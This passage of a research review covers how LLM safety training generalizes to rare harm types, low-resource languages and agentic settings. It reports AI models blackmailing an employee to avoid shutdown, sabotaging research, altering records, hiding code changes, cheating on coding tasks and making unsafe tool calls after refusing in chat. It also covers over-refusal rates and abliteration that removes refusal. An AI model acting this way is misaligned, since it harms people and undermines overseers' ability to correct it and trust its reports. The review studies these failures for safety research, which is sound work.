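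They also found that always favoring the worst task works badly. Nearly all the weight went to one task at a time, and a number puzzle called Countdown was almost left out of training. They therefore also base the weights on how fast each task is improving. On nine puzzle tasks, this method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over equal sampling and by 6 over a stronger baseline that replaces prompts that produce no gradient. Average accuracy fell as they put more emphasis on the worst task.

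The broadest test is in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Its sampler keeps a running average of each data source's loss, adds a bonus for sources it hasn't drawn from recently, and picks the source with the highest total. The table compares this method with equal sampling.

| Training and model | Worst source, equal | Worst source, adaptive | Average, equal | Average, adaptive |
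|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5 3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, GLM4 9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

The worst score rose in all six settings, and the average fell in three. The gains are mostly small, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Zang and colleagues also found that the worst source changed often, about 41 times per 1,000 steps in SFT and 31 in DPO. Some of these changes may be noise in the loss estimates, but they suggest that weights fixed before training will often favor the wrong category.

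These tests used between two and eleven categories, each with a label and examples. A developer who wants to protect against a rare type of harm must first know it exists and label examples of it, because reweighting cannot increase the influence of a category with no examples.

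## Does safety training reach harm types and languages that are rare in the data?

Safety training usually reaches harm types and languages that are rare in the data or missing from it, but it tends to work less well for them. Models trained to refuse one type of harmful request also refuse many harmful requests of other types. Training in English makes models safer in many other languages, but refusal is much less reliable in languages with very little text online, such as Khmer and Yoruba.

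### Rare harm types under ordinary DPO

Before comparing rare and common harm types, Kumar and colleagues had to clean their training data. They found that some "preferred" responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, and that 87.2% of the rejected responses in single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset were safe. Responses in the Anthropic data were often rejected for being less helpful. In one pair, the user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the rejected response declines to give it.

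They had GPT-4o-mini label every response and kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. They released the remaining 10,931 of 92,840 pairs as a dataset called PiKacHHU.

They trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs. All three were "abliterated" versions, which other developers had edited to remove their tendency to refuse. Before training, the models fulfilled 73% to 94% of the harmful requests in three benchmarks, so nearly all of their later safety came from the new data. GPT-4o-mini also sorted the training and test prompts by harm type. The last two columns show harmful response rates pooled over the three models.

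| Harm type | Share of test prompts | Share of training prompts | Ordinary DPO | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 17.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 24.8% | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 11.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 4.4% | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 3.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 7.6% | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
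| Fraud and deception | 6.4% | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 11.8% | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 3.9% | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 3.9% | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 3.2% | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Seven harm types each account for under 5% of the training prompts. Together they make up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary DPO, the harmful response rate was 29.7% on these rare types and 16.5% on the rest. The 16.5% includes a vague category labeled "other", which had the highest rate of any category. Without it, the figure would be 13.8%, so the gap between rare and common types is larger than in the published comparison.

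Rarity may not be the main cause of this gap. Political campaigning and unqualified advice had very high harmful response rates, but it is also hard to say what counts as harmful in these areas. The rarest type, child sexual abuse, had a rate of zero. Illegal activity had over twelve times malware's share of the training prompts, yet their harmful response rates were similar. Kumar and colleagues don't break down the untrained models' rates by harm type, so the models may already have been safer on some types before training.

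The test prompts also differ from the training prompts in style. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, so the models faced unfamiliar prompts even for common harm types. The starting model matters too. On the AdvBench benchmark, ordinary DPO left a harmful response rate of 45.9% for Qwen3-8B and 2.1% for Yi-1.5-9B, although both trained on nearly the same pairs. Thin coverage is a much bigger problem for a model that has to learn safety from scratch. When training started from the original versions of the three models, which still had their safety training, ordinary DPO left a harmful response rate of at most 6.7% on any benchmark.

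### An easy-to-hard curriculum

Kumar and colleagues' own method, Staged-Competence, trains on the same pairs in a different order:

1. The untrained model answers every prompt. A small language model turns this answer, the safe response and the unsafe response into vectors that represent their meaning.
2. Each pair gets a score: the similarity between the model's answer and the safe response, minus its similarity to the unsafe one. A high score means that the model already leans toward the safe response, so the pair is easy.
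3. The pairs, sorted from easy to hard, form three equal groups. Training takes one group at a time.
4. Within a group, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones.
5. After each group, the current model becomes the new reference model for DPO.

In step 4, each pair has a rank $d$ between 0 (easiest in its group) and 1 (hardest). At step $t$ of $T$, training draws only from pairs whose rank is at most

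$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\tfrac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

with $c_0 = 0.01$. Half of the group is available after a quarter of the steps.

This sounds like a change of order only, but it also changes how much each pair counts. Ignoring the tiny $c_0$, a pair of rank $d$ becomes available at time $s = t/T = d^2$. After that, its chance of selection is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, because it competes with a growing pool. Relative to the average pair, its expected number of draws is

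$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pairs in each group therefore get about twice the average weight, and the hardest get almost none. Step 5 also affects the weights, because in the DPO loss a new reference model resets every pair's margin to zero, which returns the factor that scales that pair's gradient to one half.

The staged method lowered the harmful response rate to 7.5% on the rare types and 4.4% on the rest. Kumar and colleagues stress that the rare types improved more, by 22 points against 12. Proportionally, though, the two rates fell by almost the same amount, 75% and 73%. Without the "other" row, the rate for common types fell by 84%, from 13.8% to 2.3%. So the staged method made the models safer on nearly every type of harm, but they remained relatively less safe on rare types.

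Most of the benefit seems to come from the growing pool of pairs. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the harmful response rate was 23.5% with ordinary DPO, 19.3% with a fixed easy-to-hard order, 13.9% with the growing pool alone, and 9.9% with the full method. Over-refusal stayed below 2%, and MMLU scores fell by one to three points. In single runs with Qwen3 models, the benefit grew with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion.

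Validation on held-out pairs from the same dataset would have missed nearly all of this, because the staged method ranked the safe response higher on those pairs only 1 to 3 percentage points more often than ordinary DPO did.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 45,175 pairs from another dataset, BeaverTails. This is four times as many pairs, but they cover only 4,617 prompts, about ten pairs each. After ordinary DPO, the average harmful response rate was 72% for the Llama model and 59% for Qwen, compared with 22% and 38% after training on the smaller dataset. A large number of pairs didn't guarantee good coverage, though the small number of prompts may not fully explain the higher rates, because the BeaverTails labels are probably noisier.

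### Harm types with no training examples

A cleaner way to test transfer is to leave a harm type out on purpose, as Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained only to be helpful and trained copies of it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered either many harm types, only harassment, or only illegal activity, so the copies differed only in the variety of their safety data.

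Another model wrote the safe responses by revising harmful ones to follow one of four short lists of principles, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. The table gives harmful response rates on the harm types left out of the narrow training data.

| Principles | Chemical and biological: harassment data only | Chemical and biological: broad data | Misinformation: illegal-activity data only | Misinformation: broad data |
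|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 31.9% | 13.8% | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| Deontological | 36.7% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Virtue ethics | 44.3% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Subordinate | 44.3% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 24.1% |

The starting model fulfilled 97.6% of chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of misinformation requests. On average, training on harassment data alone produced two thirds of the improvement that broad data did on chemical and biological requests, and training on illegal-activity data produced 86% of it on misinformation. That is a lot of transfer, but a model that fulfills 32% to 44% of requests about chemical and biological harm is not safe.

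Leakage between categories can't easily explain the result. Two language models checked 700 candidate prompts in each narrow category for content from the held-out category, and the researchers removed the only two prompts that either model flagged.

The choice of training category also mattered. The models trained on illegal activity fulfilled only 5% to 14% of the chemical and biological requests, about as few as the models trained on broad data. However, Del Pinal and colleagues screened the illegal-activity prompts for misinformation but not for chemical or biological content. Illegal activity also seems to overlap with the chemical and biological category, since one of that category's sample prompts asks where to buy party drugs.

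Each held-out category had only 42 or 54 test prompts. Neither of the study's two benchmarks measured over-refusal, so some of the apparent transfer could come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything that looks risky.

### Shared and category-specific signals of harm

Partial transfer makes sense if a model represents harm partly in a general way and partly in a different way for each category. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for these two parts in three chat models. They wrote pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as copying a coworker's private files and backing up one's own. For each of 11 harm categories, they averaged the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, between the harmful and the harmless prompts. This gives a vector $v_c$ for each category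 $c$. Pairs from all the categories together give a general harm vector, with unit direction $\hat v_g$. Each category's vector then splits into two parts:

$$v_c = a_c\,\hat v_g + r_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the amount of general harm in category $c$, and $r_c$ is the residual, the part at right angles to the general direction.

A simple linear model shows how this could produce partial transfer. Suppose training on category $A$ teaches a model to refuse whenever its activations point along $v_A$. The effect on category $B$ is then proportional to

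$$\langle v_A, v_B\rangle = a_A a_B + \langle r_A, r_B\rangle$$

If the residuals are unrelated, only the shared term $a_A a_B$ carries over. For two vectors of equal length, each with half of its squared length in the shared direction, training on $A$ would affect $B$ half as much as training on $B$ itself. Real training isn't linear, but the calculation shows why a harm type missing from the data can get partial protection.

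Park and colleagues tested the residuals' effects by adding each one to the activations for 100 harmless prompts. The residuals for hate and adult content made all three models much more likely to judge harmless requests as harmful, while several others had almost no effect. The categories' effects ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

This could help explain why harassment data transferred less well than illegal-activity data in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment. Harassment seems to have a strong harm signal of its own, so a model can learn to refuse it without relying much on the general harm signal. Illegal activity's own signal is weaker. But this link is speculative because the two studies used different models and Park and colleagues didn't train any.

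*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar overlap in how models produce harmful answers. In its tests, removing parameters chosen using one type of harmful request also affected answers to other types.

A model doesn't always refuse a request it judges harmful. In Qwen2.5, the hate residual raised the rate of "harmful" judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals for only 1% of prompts. The illegal-activity residual raised these judgments by only 5.1 points but caused refusals for 7.1% of prompts. The distinction between judging a request harmful and refusing it also matters for languages.

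### Safety data in several languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on preference data in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They compared three mixes: 5,457 safety examples alone (100% safety), the same number plus 30,000 general examples (15%), and about 60,000 general examples alone (0%). The total size changed along with the safety share, so comparing the mixes can't isolate the effect of the share.

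With the 15% mix, SFT followed by DPO reduced harmful responses by 54.7% overall and also improved general answers. On prompts written by native speakers, the reduction ranged from 32% in French to 79% in Arabic. Because every language had safety data, these results show that one mix can work for several languages, but they don't show that safety training carries over to a language without such data.

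The study also tested transfer between "global" harms, which people recognize everywhere, and harms that depend on local culture or history. The table gives harmful response rates for the 15% mix after SFT and DPO.

| Safety examples used | Global harms | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

The untrained model's rates were about 36% on global harms and 26% on local ones, so both kinds of data transferred well. Oddly, local examples worked best for global harms too. Aakanksha and colleagues don't have a firm explanation, and the advantage was much smaller with SFT alone. GPT-4, which judged the responses, also missed a lot of harm. It marked 14% of a sample of responses from the model trained on both kinds of data as harmful, while native speakers marked 31%.

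### Safety data in English only

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) tested whether training on English data alone can make a model less toxic in other languages. The researchers ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained them with a version of LoRA.

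Refusal can also transfer from English. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran DPO on abliterated Llama 3.1 models with four mixes of 12 European languages. Their "low-resource" languages were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives average harmful response rates.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
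|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data is not enough. The larger model's results support this, since its harmful response rate after training on English data reached 19.8% in Slovenian. But the smaller model was safer in the low-resource languages after training on English data than after training on all twelve languages, even though the English mix had only a twelfth as many pairs. Its harmful response rate there was also lower than the 18.5% of Meta's original release of the 8-billion-parameter model. Because the English mix had so few pairs, the larger model's remaining gap could come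 from the amount of data as well as from having only one language.

These results may also overstate how much safety English data can create. The Llama models had gone through safety training before abliteration, so they may have kept some ability to detect harm in all twelve languages. Training in English could then have restored their earlier tendency to refuse.

### Languages with very little data

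European languages are an easy test of whether safety training reaches rare languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies Polish as high-resource because it makes up over 1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. The paper's low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. On average, three chat models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

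Aziz and colleagues then examined the models' activations. A harm direction learned only from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, usually well. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models refuse. Adding more of the direction during generation restored many refusals.

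A method based on this needs no retraining. A small classifier, tuned with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, determines when to add the direction and when to remove it. The method widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) mostly agrees with the previous study, although its results look more pessimistic. In most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal. However, the study measured a signal for refusal, not for harm, and it suggests that models encode the relevant concepts but don't pass them on to their safety mechanisms.

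Other work on refusal supports this. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction taken from Chinese, German or Thai made models comply with about 90% or more of harmful requests in other languages where safety training was good. However, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions from languages where safety was very poor didn't reliably control refusal in any language.

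Newer models show that a language gap isn't inevitable. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated harmful requests into up to 60 languages. Qwen3.5 27B fulfilled at most 0.5% of the requests, whether in English or in translation, and Llama 3.3 70B fulfilled more in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Olmo 3.1 32B did have a gap, fulfilling none of the English originals but 13.7% of the translations. Olmo 3's published mix lists safety and multilingual prompts as separate sources, so it may contain few multilingual safety examples.

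Neuwinger and colleagues also trained several models on safety data in 44 languages, mixed with general data. For Olmo 3 7B, SFT followed by DPO cut the harmful response rate from 21.5% to 2.9%. Across the models they trained, languages missing from the safety data improved nearly as much as those in it. But the training had large side effects on Olmo. Over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and its score on grade-school math fell by about seven points. The over-refusal figure is probably too high, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that the "harmless" prompts were harmless.

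### Why toxicity and refusal may transfer differently

Li and colleagues attribute their result to neurons in mGPT that respond to toxic prompts in several languages and, when active, make toxic words in several languages more likely. DPO on English data makes these neurons less active, so toxicity falls in the other languages too. It fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The size of the drop in each language was strongly correlated with how well the model could match sentences in that language to their English translations.

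Refusal needs an extra step, because the model has to detect harm and then switch from answering to declining. If this switch works like a threshold, a moderately weaker harm signal can greatly reduce refusals. Suppose the harm scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve and the model refuses every request that scores above a fixed cutoff. If the average score dropped by 1.3 standard deviations, the refusal rate would fall from 87.9% to 43.9%. Turning down toxic neurons doesn't depend on crossing a threshold in this way.

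A result from Neuwinger and colleagues fits this account. Before they trained it, Olmo 3 7B had a toxicity rate of only 7.0% on a multilingual benchmark but fulfilled 21.5% of translated harmful requests. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The choice of languages probably also explains part of the contrast. Li and colleagues tested languages supported by a commercial toxicity detector, which excludes most of the languages where refusal fails badly. Their 17 languages include Arabic, Korean and Hindi, which Aziz and colleagues class as medium-resource, a group where refusal was only nine points lower than in high-resource languages.

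## Does safety learned in chat carry over to agents?

Safety learned in chat only partly carries over to agents. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation will often comply once it has tools. But in Anthropic's experiments, training on chat data that advised users about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated blackmail and sabotage in agentic tests. How well the reasoning was explained in the responses mattered more than how closely the data resembled the tests.

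### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* put language models to work in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learns from emails that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee called off the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short post about the later fixes. All the runs were simulated, and the 2025 study reported no such behavior in real use.

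*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the fixes. Nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for agents.

Most of the experiments further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the tests. The main measure is the misalignment rate, the percentage of runs in which the model takes the harmful option. It is usually an average over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

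### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless accidentally encouraged it.
2. Training for other abilities, such as coding, generalized badly.
3. The safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

They think the third is largely responsible. In their view, the model treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories often go, like the many science fiction stories in which an AI turns on people.

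Several results support this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to the character called Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the misalignment rate, even though the later chat training was unchanged. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model, focusing on alignment data. The misalignment rate fell slightly and leveled off early, whereas it should have risen if the alignment data had caused the blackmail.

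This is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second. The reinforcement learning runs that Kutasov and colleagues cite used only tasks that target harmlessness, so they can't show what large amounts of training on coding or tool use would do. A remedy can also work without reversing the cause, so stories about kind AIs could reduce blackmail even if training on coding had caused it.

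Training for agentic ability can weaken safety in other models. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning safety-trained models on agentic tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for accurate answers gradually undid the safety of its search queries. Penalizing queries that moved the model's activations in a harmful direction restored that safety within 200 training steps. A gap in the safety data is the best-supported explanation for Claude 4, but agentic training may also have weakened its safety.

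### Training on something close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fill the gap by training on similar situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right behavior in a situation much like the test. Choosing transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was unreliable at evaluating such situations.

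They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules and human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant discussed ethics more in the resulting responses. In one, it explains that changing performance data would falsify records and decides to argue its case openly. In a response generated without the instructions, it also rejects sabotage, but most of its analysis concerns its goals and the competing system. Training on the responses generated with the instructions cut the misalignment rate to about 3%.

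The next dataset, "difficult advice", moves away from the test altogether. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. The reply sets out the trade-offs and says that the grid's operators and leadership should decide the limit.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
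|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data did as well as the largest test-like dataset while using 1/28 as many tokens. It also did better on a broader automated audit of the model's behavior. The audit result matters more because developers can't write training scenarios for every situation an agent will meet.

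Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support for the experiments' findings.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because the model was also trained on scenarios like those in the test. Later models' pretraining data could have included descriptions of the test. The test also covers only a few kinds of misbehavior. In later simulations of agents at work, Anthropic found other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

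### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the pretraining prior directly. Anthropic's "constitution" is a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. They had Claude write many blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss the constitution or fit with it. They trained base models on these texts the way they would on ordinary pretraining data, then on a small, generic set of chats.

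A collection of more than 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rates are much higher than the 22% above because they come from a different model and only from the blackmail test.

Many of the stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations well, and narrated its reasons and its calm state of mind. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

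This is the clearest evidence that the prior matters, because the chat data stayed the same while behavior changed a lot. But 19% is still a high rate of blackmail, and the documents took about a hundred times as many tokens as the advice data.

The improvement also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model, three of which had trained on the documents, and ran the same harmlessness reinforcement learning on all four. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others. But the training did not fully change the views models gave as their own. A model trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, and even Opus 4.5 did this.

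### Tools that the model never needs

Another experiment kept the same harmful requests in the safety data but changed their setting. The original reinforcement learning tasks put a harmful request or a jailbreak in the user's message, with little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues made a second version that added tool definitions, which describe functions the model could call, and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present.

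Mixing the new tasks with the old ones made the model improve faster on the agentic tests. The post's introduction says this substantially reduced misalignment, but its results section calls the gain "small but significant".

The additions may have helped by removing a misleading cue. If no safety example comes with tools, a model can learn to be careful only when it sees no tools, just as the image classifiers in the earlier experiments learned to associate blond hair with women. Adding tool definitions to safety examples breaks that link even if the model never calls the tools. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they added the tools and system prompts together, so the gain could come from either.

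### Format, diversity or response quality?

The evidence is strongest for response quality. To build the advice dataset, Claude drafted a scenario, revised it, wrote a response, and then rewrote the response using the relevant part of the constitution. When Claude skipped rewriting the response, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When it skipped revising the scenario, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. The format and subject stayed the same, so the difference must come from the responses.

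Matching the test's format was neither necessary nor sufficient. The advice data worked even though its format differed from the test's, while the first set of test-like data roughly matched the format and mostly failed. The tool definitions suggest that matching the format can still help slightly.

Diversity is the hardest to judge because no experiment varied only the diversity of the examples while holding their number and quality fixed. Kutasov and colleagues argue for diversity because documents, advice and varied reinforcement learning tasks each helped and their benefits added up, but each also added new content.

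These results suggest that the gap in Claude 4's training was probably a shortage of examples showing how to reason when a goal conflicts with ethics or human oversight. If the safety data had lacked tool use alone, 3 million tokens of chat could hardly have fixed the problem. A chart that sorted the data by setting would have shown the lack of tool use but not the shortage of these examples.

### The same data, different lessons

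Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that even a complete description of the feedback data isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from it. They wrote two "model specs", documents that describe a model's intended values. Both called for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. They trained one copy of a Llama base model on documents discussing the first spec and another copy on documents discussing the second, then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese.

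The first model went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese data was identical for both, so it can't explain the difference.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, $B$ the hypothesis that it values American things, and $D$ the cheese data. Then

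$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The odds between them therefore stay as they were after the documents, however many cheese examples follow. The cheese data can still be evidence against a third hypothesis, that the assistant has no such values. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats did show the values less.

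The same Bayesian reasoning may explain Anthropic's results, though neural networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule. An assistant that declines to sabotage a rival could be acting ethically or just avoiding one type of trap, and 10,000 such examples can't show which. A response in which the assistant explains its ethical reasons fits the first explanation much better.

Li and colleagues also tested the method's effect on agentic misalignment in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The documents covered a spec about self-preservation, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The later training used only single-turn conversations. The table gives average misalignment rates.

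| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the Qwen2.5 model needed about one fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 32B approached zero with or without the documents.

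The contents of the spec mattered too. After training on a spec with only rules, the Qwen2.5 model twisted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

The agentic result required less generalization than the cheese result, because the spec dealt directly with the motives that the tests provoke. It also doesn't show what happens when a model reads such documents before any chat training, because the models used in these tests had already learned to chat, as one of the researchers explains in a comment under the LessWrong version, *Model spec midtraining*.

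### Results from other developers

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship program, so tests elsewhere are especially valuable. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The chat data consisted of single-turn advice on difficult situations. The researchers then tested the model in four unfamiliar settings. Two were agentic: the agentic misalignment test and a test of whether the model breaks rules to meet a performance target.

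The chat data improved results on all four tests, by amounts the team calls mild to significant. Documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chat data. These results support Anthropic's main finding and come from a different developer's model, though the recipe was much the same.

The team also found that worse tool use can be mistaken for safety transfer. The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and some models trained on them became worse at using tools. In an agentic test, a model that can't use its tools may invent an excuse that looks like a principled refusal. Mixing the new chats into ordinary SFT data, instead of training on them afterwards, reduced this loss of skill. Coding scores stayed mostly flat in the final runs, so lost skill probably doesn't explain the main result.

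OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found much less transfer from training on documents. Researchers trained one copy of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, a second copy on as many about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason in math, coding and question answering. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. On agentic tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on coding tasks, the copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

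The OpenAI result conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* and described fictional scenarios, not a spec with reasons. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Li and colleagues got their large gains only by combining documents with conversations. On a chat version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples behaved best. But the OpenAI result does show that training on a large set of stories about good AIs does not necessarily make an agent safe.

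### Refusing in words, acting through tools

Blackmail tests examine what a model does on its own initiative. A simpler question about transfer is whether a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in chat will also refuse to carry it out as an agent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as plain chat and once with tools available. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or making up an approval. The last two columns count only requests that the model refused in chat.

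| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low figure is misleading because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools to use, so part of the gap may come from that wording rather than from the presence of tools.

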